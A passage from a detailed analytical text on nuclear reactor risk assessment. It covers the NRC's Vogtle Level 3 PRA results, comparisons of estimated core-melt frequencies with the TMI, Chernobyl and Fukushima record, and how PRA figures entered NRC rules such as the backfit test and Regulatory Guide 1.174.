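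Much of the severity comes from late releases. Sancaktar and colleagues found that only about 1 percent of core melts cause a large early release, but the containment fails later in 60 to 90 percent of core melts, depending on the hazard. They followed each accident for seven days and gave almost no credit for attempts to save the containment after the molten core had broken through the reactor vessel. When they stopped the calculation after about two days, the margin below the cancer objective grew from 50 to 150. Assuming a week without effective help seems pessimistic, but stopping at two days in effect assumes that help arrives and works.

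The study also restored collective dose and economic cost, two measures that SOARCA had dropped. For one reactor at power in 2012, Cooper and colleagues give an average of 27 person-rem (0.27 person-sieverts) a year within 50 miles. At 0.05 fatal cancers per sievert, that is 0.0135 deaths per reactor-year, or about one death in 74 reactor-years. The average economic loss is $230,000 a year.

These results may not apply to other sites. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards attributed the low risk of early death at least partly to Vogtle's sparse population and favourable weather, and asked for calculations for sites without those advantages. It also asked why the uncertainty ranges were so narrow. For shutdown with FLEX, for example, the 95th percentile of the core damage frequency is only about 12 times the 5th, compared with 19 times for internal failures at Surry in NUREG-1150. The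 staff suggested that having very many inputs in a model tends to obscure the few that are highly uncertain. If so, the narrow range partly reflects the size of the model and is not reassuring.

### Shutdown risk and the credit for FLEX

The fuel in a shut-down reactor still needs cooling, often while safety equipment is out of service for maintenance. The reactor is shut down for only about 7 percent of the year, so the shutdown figure of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year means that the risk of core damage from internal failures is nearly three times as high per hour during shutdown as at power.

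The leading cause of accidents during shutdown is a loss of outside power. Another is draining too much water while lowering the level to the middle of the main coolant pipes before refuelling, which leaves little time before the remaining water boils. The largest share of the accident risk, about 45 percent in the 2012 model, comes from periods when the space above the open reactor is flooded for refuelling. The water gives operators plenty of time to respond, but these periods are long and much of the backup equipment is under maintenance. The risk of early death is about twice as high as when the reactor is at power because the containment may already be open when the accident starts.

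For FLEX, Wood and colleagues did not model each pump, hose and human action. They gave the whole strategy a single failure probability of 0.3 and used it only in station blackouts. They assigned another 0.3 to the chance that operators fail to keep a steam-driven pump running after the plant has lost all its installed power. When the steam generators can cool the reactor, both measures must fail before the core melts:

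0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

When the steam generators are unavailable, only FLEX can help, so the failure probability is 0.3. The team chose these numbers by judgement, drawing on the NRC's models of 70 plants, and then tested other values:

| FLEX fails | Steam-driven pump fails | Reduction in core damage frequency | Core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | No credit | – | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
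| 0.5 | 0.5 | 37% | about 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 49% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 | 0 | 66% | about 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The team concluded that a more detailed estimate would add little to the project, though a regulatory decision might require one. That seems right, because even if FLEX never worked, the frequency would only return to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, about three times the figure for perfect equipment. Multiplying the two probabilities does assume that the failures are unrelated, and one confused or exhausted crew could easily fail at both tasks. SOARCA, by contrast, had given portable equipment either full credit or none, without estimating the chance of failure.

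At power, the benefit of FLEX depends heavily on the hazard. Core damage from high winds falls by about two-thirds and from internal failures by more than half, but from earthquakes by less than a quarter and from fires by only 13 percent. The analysts assumed that FLEX was less likely to succeed after a fire or an earthquake, even though the NRC ordered the programme mainly to deal with extreme natural events.

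Some of the at-power improvement comes from new seals for the main coolant pumps, which had been a major problem in the Zion studies, rather than from portable equipment. However, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considered the credit for FLEX conservative, because the staff had not counted equipment brought from off site or any use of FLEX after a pipe break.

### Accidents at both reactors

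Earlier NRC studies had treated each reactor in isolation. For Vogtle, the staff looked for ways in which problems at one unit could coincide with problems at the other. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes the method. The two units share little beyond the switchyards, an alternative power source, some emergency water supplies and portable pumps, and several connected buildings. But they contain identical equipment, their operators follow the same procedures, and the same earthquake would shake both.

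The staff started from the cut sets of the single-reactor model. A cut set is a combination of failures just sufficient to damage the core. For each one, they estimated how often the same accident would damage both cores:

F₂ = F₁ × (I₂ / I₁) × (c + p − c × p)

- F₂ is the frequency with which both cores suffer damage.
- F₁ is the frequency with which this cut set damages the core of Unit 1.
- I₁ is how often the initiating event strikes Unit 1, and I₂ how often it strikes both units.
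- c is the coupling factor, the chance that the failure at Unit 1 also occurs at Unit 2.
- p is the chance that the event leads to core damage at one unit, which covers the case where Unit 2 fails independently.

Take an accident in which the grid fails and a shared defect disables Unit 1's diesel generators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid fails at Unit 1 once in 100 years, that 80 percent of these failures affect both units, and that this cut set damages Unit 1's core once in a million years. Suppose also that p is 0.001. With a coupling factor of 0.2:

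F₂ = 10⁻⁶ × 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.001 − 0.0002) = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per year

With a coupling factor of 1.0, so that the defect always disables both units' generators:

F₂ = 10⁻⁶ × 0.8 × (1.0 + 0.001 − 0.001) = 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year

If the units were fully independent, c would be zero and the result would be 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, 200 times lower than when c is 0.2. Almost all of the result therefore comes from the coupling factor.

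The staff used 0.2 for most common-cause failures and 1.0 for very large groups of identical components, some operator actions such as restoring outside power, and many earthquake failures. They meant these values to be cautious, because operating records contain too few such failures to support better ones. The method also tends to overestimate the risk because, when a cut set includes a further, unrelated failure at Unit 1, the formula does not require the same failure at Unit 2.

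The coupling factor serves the same purpose as the square-root method in the Reactor Safety Study, and it is also based on judgement. But its meaning is plain, and a critic who prefers a value of 0.1 can use that instead and see the effect.

Adding up the accidents gives a frequency of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year for damage to both cores, or about once in 77,000 years. The table compares Cooper and Kuritzky's results with the single-reactor frequencies for the 2012 plant:

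| Hazard | Core damage at one given reactor | Core damage at both | Both as a share of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal failures | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 8% |
| Fires | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5% |
| Earthquakes | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | about 60% |
| High winds | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6% |

Earthquakes cause a small part of the single-reactor risk but more than half of the risk to both reactors. In the model, when the ground acceleration exceeds 1.5 g, an earthquake that damages one core always damages the other. The assumption of full correlation contributes to this result, though preliminary calculations suggested it did not exaggerate the total much. Among internal failures, the main contributor is the loss of the service water system, which cools equipment throughout the plant.

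Cooper and Kuritzky put the total for a single reactor at 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, somewhat below the figure in the at-power volume. On their numbers, the frequency of damage to at least one of the two cores is:

2 × 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ − 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year

That is about once in 4,200 years. Subtracting the overlap makes little difference to this frequency. The overlap matters more for the size of the accident, since two damaged cores can release about twice as much radioactive material as one and both need the same emergency crews.

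### Reactors and fuel pools together

A release from Vogtle's spent fuel pools is much less likely than one from a reactor but would do more harm. Dividing the yearly averages in Cooper and colleagues' comparison by the release frequencies gives an average loss of about $14 billion for a pool release and $1.4 billion for a reactor release. The collective dose is about five times as high for a pool release. The comparison has no entry for the dry casks, but the staff found no link between the casks and reactor accidents.

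The staff worked through one accident that involved both reactors and the pools, caused by an earthquake of 1.1 to 1.5 g. They picked this strength because the pools and the containments would need the same equipment at the same time. The shaking would crack the pools' liners and slosh water out, and workers would have about ten hours to start refilling the pools with a portable pump. They would have about 22 hours to spray the containments, using the same kind of equipment, water supplies and operators. The pools could wait for days after a weaker earthquake, but a stronger one might uncover the fuel at once, and radiation would keep workers away.

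The estimated frequency of this combined release is 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or once in 32 million years. In the worst combination the staff examined, an average person within ten miles would have about a 1 in 470 chance of a fatal cancer. The resulting yearly risk is less than a thousandth of that from one reactor at power. SOARCA had avoided the question of which reactor would get the pump, so even one worked example is an advance.

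The Vogtle study is only one example. The staff called it a proof of concept and never calculated a total risk for the whole site. They also left fires, earthquakes and high winds out of the shutdown study because they lacked the methods and resources to include them. Although the study is labeled "full-scope" and covers every source of radioactivity, it therefore omits some combinations of source, hazard and operating state.

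Cooper and colleagues give a frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for releases from both reactors after an earthquake of this strength. The companion paper puts the frequency of the earthquake itself at 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, and a release cannot be more frequent than the earthquake that causes it. The first figure is probably inflated in a way that Sancaktar and colleagues describe in the at-power volume. Adding the probabilities of overlapping accidents works well when they are tiny, but it overstates the total when many components are almost certain to fail. Two overlapping accidents with a probability of 0.8 each, for example, would add up to 1.6. Cooper and colleagues also give a cancer risk for shutdown about three times the one Wood and colleagues published, a difference that is harder to account for and that they do not explain.

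### The draft summary and the comments on it

In May 2026 the NRC published a draft of Volume 1, which summarizes the whole project, and asked for comments by 20 July. The NRC's official notice, *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026), describes the draft as completing the project, after 21 earlier draft reports. It says the summary also covers possible uses of the results and topics for further research.

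Anderson (2026) replied for the NEI on 17 July in *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*. She argued that the project confirms the large safety margins of US reactors and gives no basis for requiring full Level 3 studies of existing plants. She also opposed the widespread use of multi-reactor and shutdown studies. She wrote that someone should define a regulatory purpose for such work and show that the benefits justify the cost before the NRC or the industry spends more on it. She thought Level 3 studies could be useful for advanced reactors but should remain optional.

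The NEI's members would have to pay for any new studies, but the argument has some merit. Vogtle's cancer risk is 30 to 50 times below the objective, so even a large omission from the study would be unlikely to change the finding that the plant meets it. The claim about US reactors in general is weaker, because the NRC studied only one site, and the Advisory Committee had warned that its low risks might not apply to others. The cancer margin also does not settle whether core damage is rare enough, since Vogtle's core damage frequency is close to the NRC's benchmark even with FLEX.

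Anderson also credited FLEX with cutting core damage frequency by about a factor of two, which matches the shutdown result. At power, where most of the risk lies, the reduction is 38 percent (a factor of 1.6), and part of it comes from the new pump seals.

Few others took part in the earlier rounds of comment. NRC's *L3PRA Project Volumes 2 and 3 FRN and Public Comments and Responses* (2025) lists only the NEI's Anderson, a group of reactor owners and one other individual. According to NRC's *L3PRA Project Volume 4 FRN and Public Comments and Responses* (2025), five people or organisations, including the reactor developer NuScale, commented on the fire, earthquake and wind volume, and the NRC took almost two years to publish its replies. The shutdown volume drew two comments, which the NRC answered in June 2026. All the organisations named in these lists belong to the industry, whereas environmental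 groups had contested SOARCA and the Indian Point studies in detail.

The NRC does not appear to have published a final version of the summary by early October 2026.

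## The estimates compared with real accidents

In 1975 the industry had too little experience to test the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. It now has much more, including three famous accidents, but still not enough to settle most arguments about accident frequency.

### Counting melts in the United States

US plants had run for about 400 reactor-years when Three Mile Island Unit 2 melted in 1979. The fleet later grew to more than 100 reactors, and Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 under NRC oversight, one of which had yet to restart. That makes roughly 5,000 reactor-years in all, with one melt at a large commercial plant. (Fermi 1, a small sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, partly melted in 1966, but the Reactor Safety Study did not cover reactors of that type.)

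If melts happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. At the study's rate, the expected number μ and the chance of at least one melt are:

μ = 5,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.25

1 − e^(−0.25) = 22%

A single melt is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low. The observed rate, one in 5,000 reactor-years, is four times the estimate, but its 90 percent interval runs from about one in 97,000 to one in 1,050. That interval covers nearly the whole range the study gave for its estimate, from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000.

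The accident record can rule out some high estimates but is too short to confirm low ones. After reviewing the owners' study, the NRC estimated that Indian Point Unit 2 would have one core melt in 1,000 reactor-years. If that rate had applied to every US reactor since 1979, four or five more melts would have been expected, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 percent. A fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 3,000 years without a melt to show with 95 percent confidence that melts happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

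### Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three

The world's reactors provide more data but differ more from each other. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The three are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Counting each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately raises the number to five. Around 400 reactors have been running since the paper appeared, so the total is now about 20,000 reactor-years.

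| | Fukushima as one accident | Fukushima as three melts |
|---|---|---|
| Number observed | 3 | 5 |
| Observed rate per reactor-year | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Number expected at the Reactor Safety Study's rate | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of seeing at least that many | 8% | 0.4% |

The 0.4 percent probability is misleading because the Poisson formula assumes independent events, and one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total is three, and the probability of three or more by chance at the study's rate is about 8 percent. A comparison of averages should still count all five melts, because a core damage frequency applies to each reactor. On that count, the world has had five times as many melts as the study's rate implies.

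Lower estimates fit the record much less well. If accidents happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more by now would be about 0.1 percent. If they happened once in a million reactor-years, it would be about 1 in 760,000. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) concluded that the record rules out the industry's risk assessments with high confidence, even if safety standards vary between countries and over time. That conclusion is convincing for claims of one accident in a million reactor-years across the world's existing reactors, but the record does not rule out the Reactor Safety Study's much higher figure.

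Some published estimates are higher because they include more accidents. *General Conclusions*, a chapter in a book on nuclear accidents, counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or one in 1,300. The count can reach 11 if it includes early accidents at plants such as Chapelcross in Scotland and Saint-Laurent in France, whose gas-cooled reactors have little in common with American ones. Estimates made soon after Fukushima are also higher because the period they cover ends just after an accident.

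The estimated risk also depends on the statistical model. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Rangel and Lévêque estimated that Fukushima raised the risk of a melt somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten. A simple count of melts, which rose from two to five, would have raised it by a factor of 2.5 at most. Their model gives recent years more weight, so the 25 years without a melt after Chernobyl had lowered the estimate before Fukushima raised it.

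In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) showed that, for 400 reactors, a rate based on past events implies a major accident every 25 years, while a rate from risk assessments implies one every 2,500 years.

Other researchers measure accidents by their cost. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) covers 174 accidents since 1946 and estimates a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) estimates the same chance over a period of 60 to 150 years. Such estimates are bound to be unstable, because Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 percent of the damage in the first paper's dataset.

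### Whether past accidents apply to present plants

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists the usual replies from other countries after an accident: we don't build reactors that way, we don't operate them that way, and we understand the physics. The argument about design is strong for Chernobyl, where the reactor could surge in power and lacked a Western-style containment, but weak for Fukushima, where the reactors that melted down were General Electric boiling water reactors with the same type of containment as Peach Bottom.

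NRC commissioner George Apostolakis explained in *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014) that global statistics are based on accidents at whole plants, while a PRA starts from data on components. A PRA can therefore account for a new pump or a better procedure immediately, whereas the effect takes decades to show up in a global average. But a PRA can also leave out an accident that the global average includes.

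There is good evidence that plants have improved. In the dataset in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million has fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) examined near misses, mainly at Western plants, and found a large improvement since Three Mile Island. Its estimate of recent core damage frequency was similar to the values in PRAs.

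This improvement makes old accidents a poorer guide to the risk at today's plants, but it also leaves less experience for testing estimates of that risk. If a plant's defenders can discount every accident that led to an improvement, no past accident can count against their current estimate.

### The precursor programme

The Lewis group recommended that the NRC study precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979. The first major report, written at Oak Ridge by Minarick and Kukielka, came out in June 1982 and covered 1969 to 1979.

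For each event, analysts ask how likely core damage was, given what had actually failed. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls this the conditional core damage probability. For a fault that lasted some time without causing an accident, such as a broken generator, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years gives a rough core damage frequency:

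frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / reactor-years

The Three Mile Island accident has a core-melt probability of 1 because the core melted. Over about 400 reactor-years, that accident alone contributes 2.5 core melts per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 50 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

Oak Ridge estimated a frequency of roughly two to five severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for the first period. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that this was far too high, partly because the analysts had given operators and backup equipment too little credit. The Lewis group had suspected a similar bias in the Reactor Safety Study. The programme used real events to replace some guesses about how often equipment fails, but it still needed a model to estimate what might have happened next.

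The best-known later precursor was at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the coolant. The NRC's analysts later estimated that this damage, together with other faults that could have hampered emergency cooling, had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

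In 2000 Lochbaum had complained that risk studies assumed reactor vessels could not fail, plants always met safety requirements and plant designs had no faults. The corrosion at Davis-Besse gave his complaint some support. The models did include the loss-of-coolant accident that a hole in the lid would have caused, but their accident frequencies did not allow for an owner overlooking this much corrosion.

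Even so, Davis-Besse barely changes the fleet's average. Spread over a decade of about 1,000 reactor-years, it adds 6 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, about an eighth of the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

The NRC now screens the reports that owners must file after certain faults and shutdowns. Analysts screened 165 reports from 2024, examined 24 in detail and found nine precursors, plus a tenth from an inspection finding (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The usual threshold for a precursor is an added core damage probability of one in a million, but it can be higher for events that disrupt a running plant. A transformer fire at Waterford, at 6 in a million, was not a precursor because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million, although an event at South Texas counted at 4 in a million.

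Hunter reported 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, and no significant overall trend within the decade. He took this as evidence that the owners and the NRC were managing risk effectively. The low total supports this view, but the lack of a trend is weaker evidence, because two losses of outside power account for about 65 percent of the decade's precursor risk. The other 72 events could become much more or less common without changing the total risk much.

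Failures of emergency diesel generators, which prevent station blackouts, caused 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history.

### The blackout at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The three that were running shut down, and the diesel generators started. About 40 minutes later a tsunami more than 14 metres high flooded the site, which was protected only against waves about 8 metres lower. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating-current power, and the cores of Units 1 to 3 eventually melted.

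Risk analysts had long treated station blackouts as a leading danger, but most studies had not examined a flood that would disable several reactors and their backup power together. After such a flood led to three meltdowns at Fukushima, NRC staff made rough risk estimates for US sites with more than one reactor. *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Nuclear Power Plant Site Risks* puts every site below the cancer objective. The estimates include earthquakes and tornadoes but not external floods, because neither the staff nor the owners had estimated how often floods would damage a core.

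SOARCA was nearly finished when Fukushima happened, and an appendix to the NRC report compares the two. The closest match is between Units 2 and 3 and the unmitigated long-term blackout at Peach Bottom:

| | Fukushima Units 2 and 3 | SOARCA calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-driven pump kept running | 70 hours (Unit 2), 21 hours (Unit 3) | 5 hours |
| Release began | Third day (Unit 2), second day (Unit 3) | 20 hours |
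| Likely main route of hydrogen out of the containment | Past the seals of its lid | Through a hole melted in its steel shell |
| Reactor building flooded by 48 hours | No | Yes |

In SOARCA's simulation of Peach Bottom, the batteries ran out after four hours. The operators could then no longer see the water level, so they left the pump running at a constant rate. It overfilled the reactor and flooded its own turbine about an hour later. Fukushima's batteries were designed to last eight hours, compared with two at Peach Bottom, and workers brought in portable generators to restore the instruments. Fukushima's pumps also kept running in water hotter than their design allowed, which the SOARCA model did not account for.

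Part of the timing gap therefore came from differences between the plants and part from the model's pessimistic assumption about the pump. According to the appendix, SOARCA predicted core damage and the release at 20 hours, but in the main report's table core damage starts at 9 hours.

Unit 1 was more like SOARCA's short-term blackout. It had no steam-driven pump of this kind and lost direct-current power immediately after the tsunami. Its building exploded about a day after the earthquake.

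The explosions were larger than SOARCA had predicted. The longer the pumps ran, the more heat they carried into the containment, raising its pressure before the core was damaged. Hydrogen from the hot cladding raised the pressure further, which probably lifted the containment lid enough for gas to leak into the building. SOARCA modelled this leak, but in its long-term run the melt broke through the steel shell soon after the leak began. In Unit 4, which had no fuel in its reactor, the hydrogen probably came from Unit 3 through connected ventilation pipes.

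The model was more accurate about the size of the release. The United Nations committee on radiation later estimated that 1 to 3 percent of the radioactive caesium in the three reactors reached the air. The NRC had calculated 2 percent or less for SOARCA's accidents, while the worst release in the 1982 siting study was 67 percent. But three reactors released material at Fukushima, and substantial releases continued beyond 48 hours, when SOARCA assumed workers would stop them.

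### Reconstructing the accidents

The Department of Energy and the NRC began reconstructing the accidents with MELCOR, and Sandia did much of the work. The NRC appendix reports an early finding that the water in the containments of Units 2 and 3 became hot enough to threaten the pumps. The analysts did not know exactly how the operators had controlled the pumps or how much water later reached the cores, so they had to assume some of these inputs. A match with the recorded pressures shows that the code can describe the accident, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be.

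Evidence from inside the reactors has come slowly. In 2011 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that most of Unit 1's fuel had fallen through the reactor vessel, eroded the concrete below to a depth of about 70 centimetres and stayed within the pedestal that supports the vessel. Robots later found bare reinforcing steel where the pedestal's concrete had disappeared, and deposits outside its opening. These findings support the claim that the melt attacked the concrete, but how far it spread is uncertain. In 2024 TEPCO recovered its first sample of melted fuel debris, weighing less than a gram, from Unit 2. It is still not known whether the melt reached a containment's steel shell, the question that divided the experts for NUREG-1150.

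### Errors of calculation and errors of omission

SOARCA had included this type of accident, but its calculations were wrong about the pump and the hydrogen leak. The errors partly offset each other, since the pump gave the operators more time and the explosions made their work harder. Better models and evidence can correct such errors.

The operators' performance at Fukushima fell between SOARCA's mitigated and unmitigated runs. They kept two reactors cool for much longer than in the unmitigated run but could not prevent the cores from melting. SOARCA did not include a human reliability analysis, which could have estimated the probability of such partial success.

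SOARCA also left out the ways an accident at one reactor can hinder work at another, because it treated each reactor separately. At Fukushima, workers at Unit 2 had just connected a temporary power cable to a pump when Unit 1 exploded, and the debris damaged the cable and the power supply vehicle. The NRC replied that a tsunami was very unlikely at Peach Bottom or Surry and that American plants could call on extensive outside help. The point about tsunamis is fair, but an earthquake or a river flood could also damage several reactors and block the roads that outside help would need.

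SOARCA also left out spent fuel pools. In *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*, von Hippel and Schoeppner argued that a pool fire nearly happened at Fukushima. They estimated that 35 million people might have had to relocate if one had occurred and the wind had blown towards Tokyo.

A rough calculation shows how much an omitted hazard can matter. A great tsunami struck the coast near Fukushima in 869. If a flood large enough to overwhelm the plant came once in 1,000 years and always melted the core of a running reactor, it alone would give each reactor a core damage frequency of 10⁻³ per year. That is 20 times the Reactor Safety Study's total and more than 300 times SOARCA's frequency for the long-term blackout at Peach Bottom.

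## How the estimates entered regulation

Tom Murley, who later ran the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) office that regulates reactors, recalled that the January 1979 statement on the Reactor Safety Study "had a chilling effect on the staff". The effect faded after the Three Mile Island accident. By 1982, according to the NRC's historian, chairman Nunzio Palladino considered probabilistic risk assessment important to licensing reviews, new requirements, reactor designs, and priorities for research and inspections.

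### The safety goals and their substitutes

The NRC's 1986 policy statement adopted the two health objectives as goals, so a plant can miss them without breaking the law. Few plants had the Level 3 PRA required to compare them with the goals, so the NRC needed substitutes that a Level 1 or Level 2 study could supply.

The 1986 statement proposed that large releases should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff spent years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993, because the limit would have been much stricter than the health objectives. In 1990 the commissioners had endorsed a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year as a benchmark. The NRC's 1998 guidance on licence changes set a benchmark of 10⁻⁵ for large early releases.

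Dividing each health objective by its substitute gives the conditional risk at which the two are equivalent:

early death: 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁵ = 0.05

fatal cancer: 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁴ = 0.02

A plant that meets the core damage benchmark therefore also meets the cancer objective, unless a melt would give the average person within ten miles more than a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer. In the Vogtle study, the chance is about 1 in 2,300. At that risk, a reactor could melt about once every 200 years and still meet the cancer objective, and a fleet of 95 such reactors would have a melt every two or three years. No regulator could accept melts that often, so the core damage benchmark is the stricter limit in practice.

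In a 1983 remark that Lochbaum reprints, Robert Bernero, the NRC official who had defended the siting study, said the nuclear community "got hung up on the safety-goal application" of PRA and neglected its use in managing risk. He said that use had anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island.

### Failure to shut down, blackouts and the 1988 search

In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system at Salem in New Jersey failed twice in four days, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. The NRC had argued with the industry about such failures for more than a decade. Its 1984 rule required boiling water reactors to have the automatic pump trip that had cut Peach Bottom's calculated risk by a factor of ten, along with other backup equipment. Pressurised water reactors had to have a separate way of starting their backup feedwater pumps. Reactors from two manufacturers also needed a second,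 independent system for releasing the control rods, but the NRC exempted Westinghouse plants because it calculated that the safety gain would be too small to justify the cost.

The 1988 station blackout rule addressed an accident that risk studies had repeatedly ranked among the largest contributors to risk. Each plant had to show that it could keep its core cool without alternating-current power for a set time, usually four or eight hours. The time depended on how reliable the plant's emergency generators were and on how often and for how long the plant was likely to lose grid power. This was a sensible use of the data, but the data came from ordinary power failures, not from events like the blackout at Fukushima, which lasted for days.

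Also in 1988, the NRC asked every owner to search its plant for vulnerabilities to severe accidents. Lochbaum notes that all the owners chose to do a PRA and that most stopped at Level 2. In 1991 the NRC extended the request to earthquakes, fires and other external events. The purpose was to make owners examine their own plants, an exercise that had produced useful results at Zion and Indian Point. The request set no limit for plants to meet.

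### The cost-benefit test

Under its backfit rule, the NRC must usually find that a new requirement for an existing plant would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. It does not consider cost if the change is necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum the law requires.

To compare safety with cost, the NRC puts a price on radiation dose:

benefit = reduction in accident frequency × collective dose per accident × dollars per person-rem × years

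The staff add the property damage and other losses that the change would avert. The NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000 for many years, doubled that figure in 1995, and now uses about $5,000. It calculates the current figure by multiplying the value placed on preventing one death, about $9 million, by the risk of a fatal cancer or similar harm from one rem, about 0.00057.

The Vogtle results would justify little spending under this test. At $5,000 per person-rem, the study's average dose of 27 person-rem a year from one reactor at power is worth $135,000 a year, and adding its estimate of economic loss brings the total to $365,000 a year. An upgrade that prevented every such accident for 20 years would be worth about $7.3 million, before discounting and excluding damage to the plant, and one that halved the risk would be worth half as much. If the study's accident frequency is ten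 times too low, these benefits are also ten times too low.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

Sweden, France, Germany and Switzerland installed filtered vents, which the NRC had considered for Indian Point but not required. After Fukushima, the NRC required reliable vents at American boiling water reactors with the smaller types of containment, but did not require filters.

In November 2012 the staff recommended filters too. Their own cost-benefit calculation did not support this, because the estimated accident frequency was so low. They based the recommendation on defence in depth and on uncertainty about the estimates. The industry objected that the filters were expensive and that other measures could achieve as much.

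A simple calculation with invented costs shows how much depends on the frequency. Suppose a filter costs $15 million, lasts 20 years and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the core melted:

- At one melt in 100,000 reactor-years, the expected benefit is 20 × 10⁻⁵ × $10 billion = $2 million, and the filter fails the test.
- At one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, the world's record when all three Fukushima melts count, the benefit is $50 million, and the filter passes easily.

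In March 2013 the commissioners declined to order filters. They required vents that would work during a severe accident and told the staff to study filtering in a separate rulemaking. The staff later found that pumping water onto the molten core would provide much of the benefit of filters, and that the cancer risk was already far below the health objective. In August 2015 the commissioners ended the rulemaking.

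The finding about water was a good argument against filters because it identified a cheaper way to reduce releases. The comparison with the health objective was a weaker argument because that objective excludes contaminated land, which was the main harm at Fukushima and the main harm a filter would prevent.

### Relaxing requirements under Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC's 1995 policy statement called for greater use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. It said PRA should complement the older engineering rules and defence in depth, and help remove unnecessary conservatism. Until then the NRC had used risk studies mostly to add requirements, but plant owners could now use them systematically to request reductions.

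Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in 1998, set out how the staff would judge such requests:

| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Acceptable |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considered if the plant's totals are below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Not normally considered |

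The change must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins, and the owner must monitor its effects.

Lochbaum cites a case in which the NRC let an owner test a piece of equipment every three months instead of every month. Take a backup pump that develops a hidden fault once in a million hours, the rate used earlier for standby equipment. With monthly tests, the chance that it is broken when needed is 360 in a million. With quarterly tests it is 1,080 in a million, an increase of 7.2 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose that once in 1,000 reactor-years an accident occurs in which only this pump can save the core. Then:

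increase in core damage frequency = 10⁻³ × 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ = 7.2 × 10⁻⁷

That increase is below 10⁻⁶, so the request passes the core damage test. Testing only once a year would add 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is acceptable only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴. Vogtle as it stood in 2012 would not meet that limit, but it would with FLEX, the post-Fukushima backup equipment.

Comparing two runs of the same model cancels out many errors in the total, but not errors in the parts that the change affects. If the pump's faults were ten times as common, for example, quarterly testing would add 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ instead.

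The two tests also make it easier to relax a requirement than to add one, because a new requirement must substantially improve safety, while a relaxation may slightly reduce it. The NRC staff admitted in 1998, in a passage Lochbaum quotes, that it might be very difficult to show that risk-informed changes would substantially increase protection. Some relaxation is still reasonable, because unnecessary equipment testing causes wear, exposes workers to radiation and can leave a valve in the wrong position.

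### Finding weaknesses and cutting inspections

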